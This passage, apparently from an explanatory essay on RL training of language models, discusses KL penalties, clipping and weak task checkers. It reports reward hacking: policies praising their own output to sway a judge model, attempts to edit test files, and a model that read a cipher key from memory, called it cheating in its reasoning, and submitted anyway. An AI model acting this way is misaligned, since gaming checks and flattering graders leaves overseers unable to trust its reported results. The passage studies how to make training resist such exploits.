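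Qi and colleagues have good reason to value this freedom. When they removed clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a small model learned substantially faster, because clipping had mostly been limiting updates to rare tokens at points where the model was unsure how to continue. Such tokens can begin a new line of reasoning or an attempt to edit the test file, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

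Defenders of these recipes reply that the reward is now much harder to exploit. Lambert writes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, so the KL penalty matters less. Developers also use rule-based checks to make other rewards harder to exploit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, found that policies could influence a judge model by praising their own output, so it based part of the reward on a rule-based check that such praise can't affect.

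This is a good argument when the checker compares a number with a known answer, but agent tasks are harder to check. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Ivison and colleagues used the language model GPT 5.6 Sol to review their 14,601 training tasks. It classified 76% as having checks too weak to establish that the agent had finished the task, and another 11% as leaking the answer or the tests. Only 8% had no apparent problem. The researchers then used the same model to write stricter checks and remove the leaks.

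A policy trained with weak checks may not have exploited them. Training on the original tasks raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate test of command-line work, from 41.9% to 57.2%, and its scores on software and maths problems also rose. A brief review of the trained model's answers on another benchmark found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory. In its reasoning, it described this as cheating, but it submitted the answer anyway. The benchmark's tests rejected both answers, but weaker checks might have accepted them.

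The analysis of noisy checkers by Rad and colleagues helps show what a penalty could add. J is again the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In their analysis, the penalty's pull on the share of wrong answers is β times the change in that share's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of wrong to correct answers). So if training maximizes the average reward minus the penalty, the odds of a wrong answer at the optimum are the starting odds times exp(−J/β).

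Suppose β = 0.1 and the starting policy is wrong half the time. With a good checker (J = 0.7), the share of wrong answers falls to about 0.1%, so the penalty barely reduces accuracy. With a slightly misleading checker (J = −0.1), wrong answers rise to 73%, whereas without a penalty they would approach 100%. With β = 0.001, the penalty gives practically no protection against the misleading checker.

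This calculation supports keeping a fairly strong penalty, but it includes only the change in the balance between right and wrong answers. As a real policy learns to reason, the style and length of its answers also change. At β = 0.1, the 10,000-token solution from the earlier example would lose 20 points of reward for drifting 200 nats, even if it were correct.
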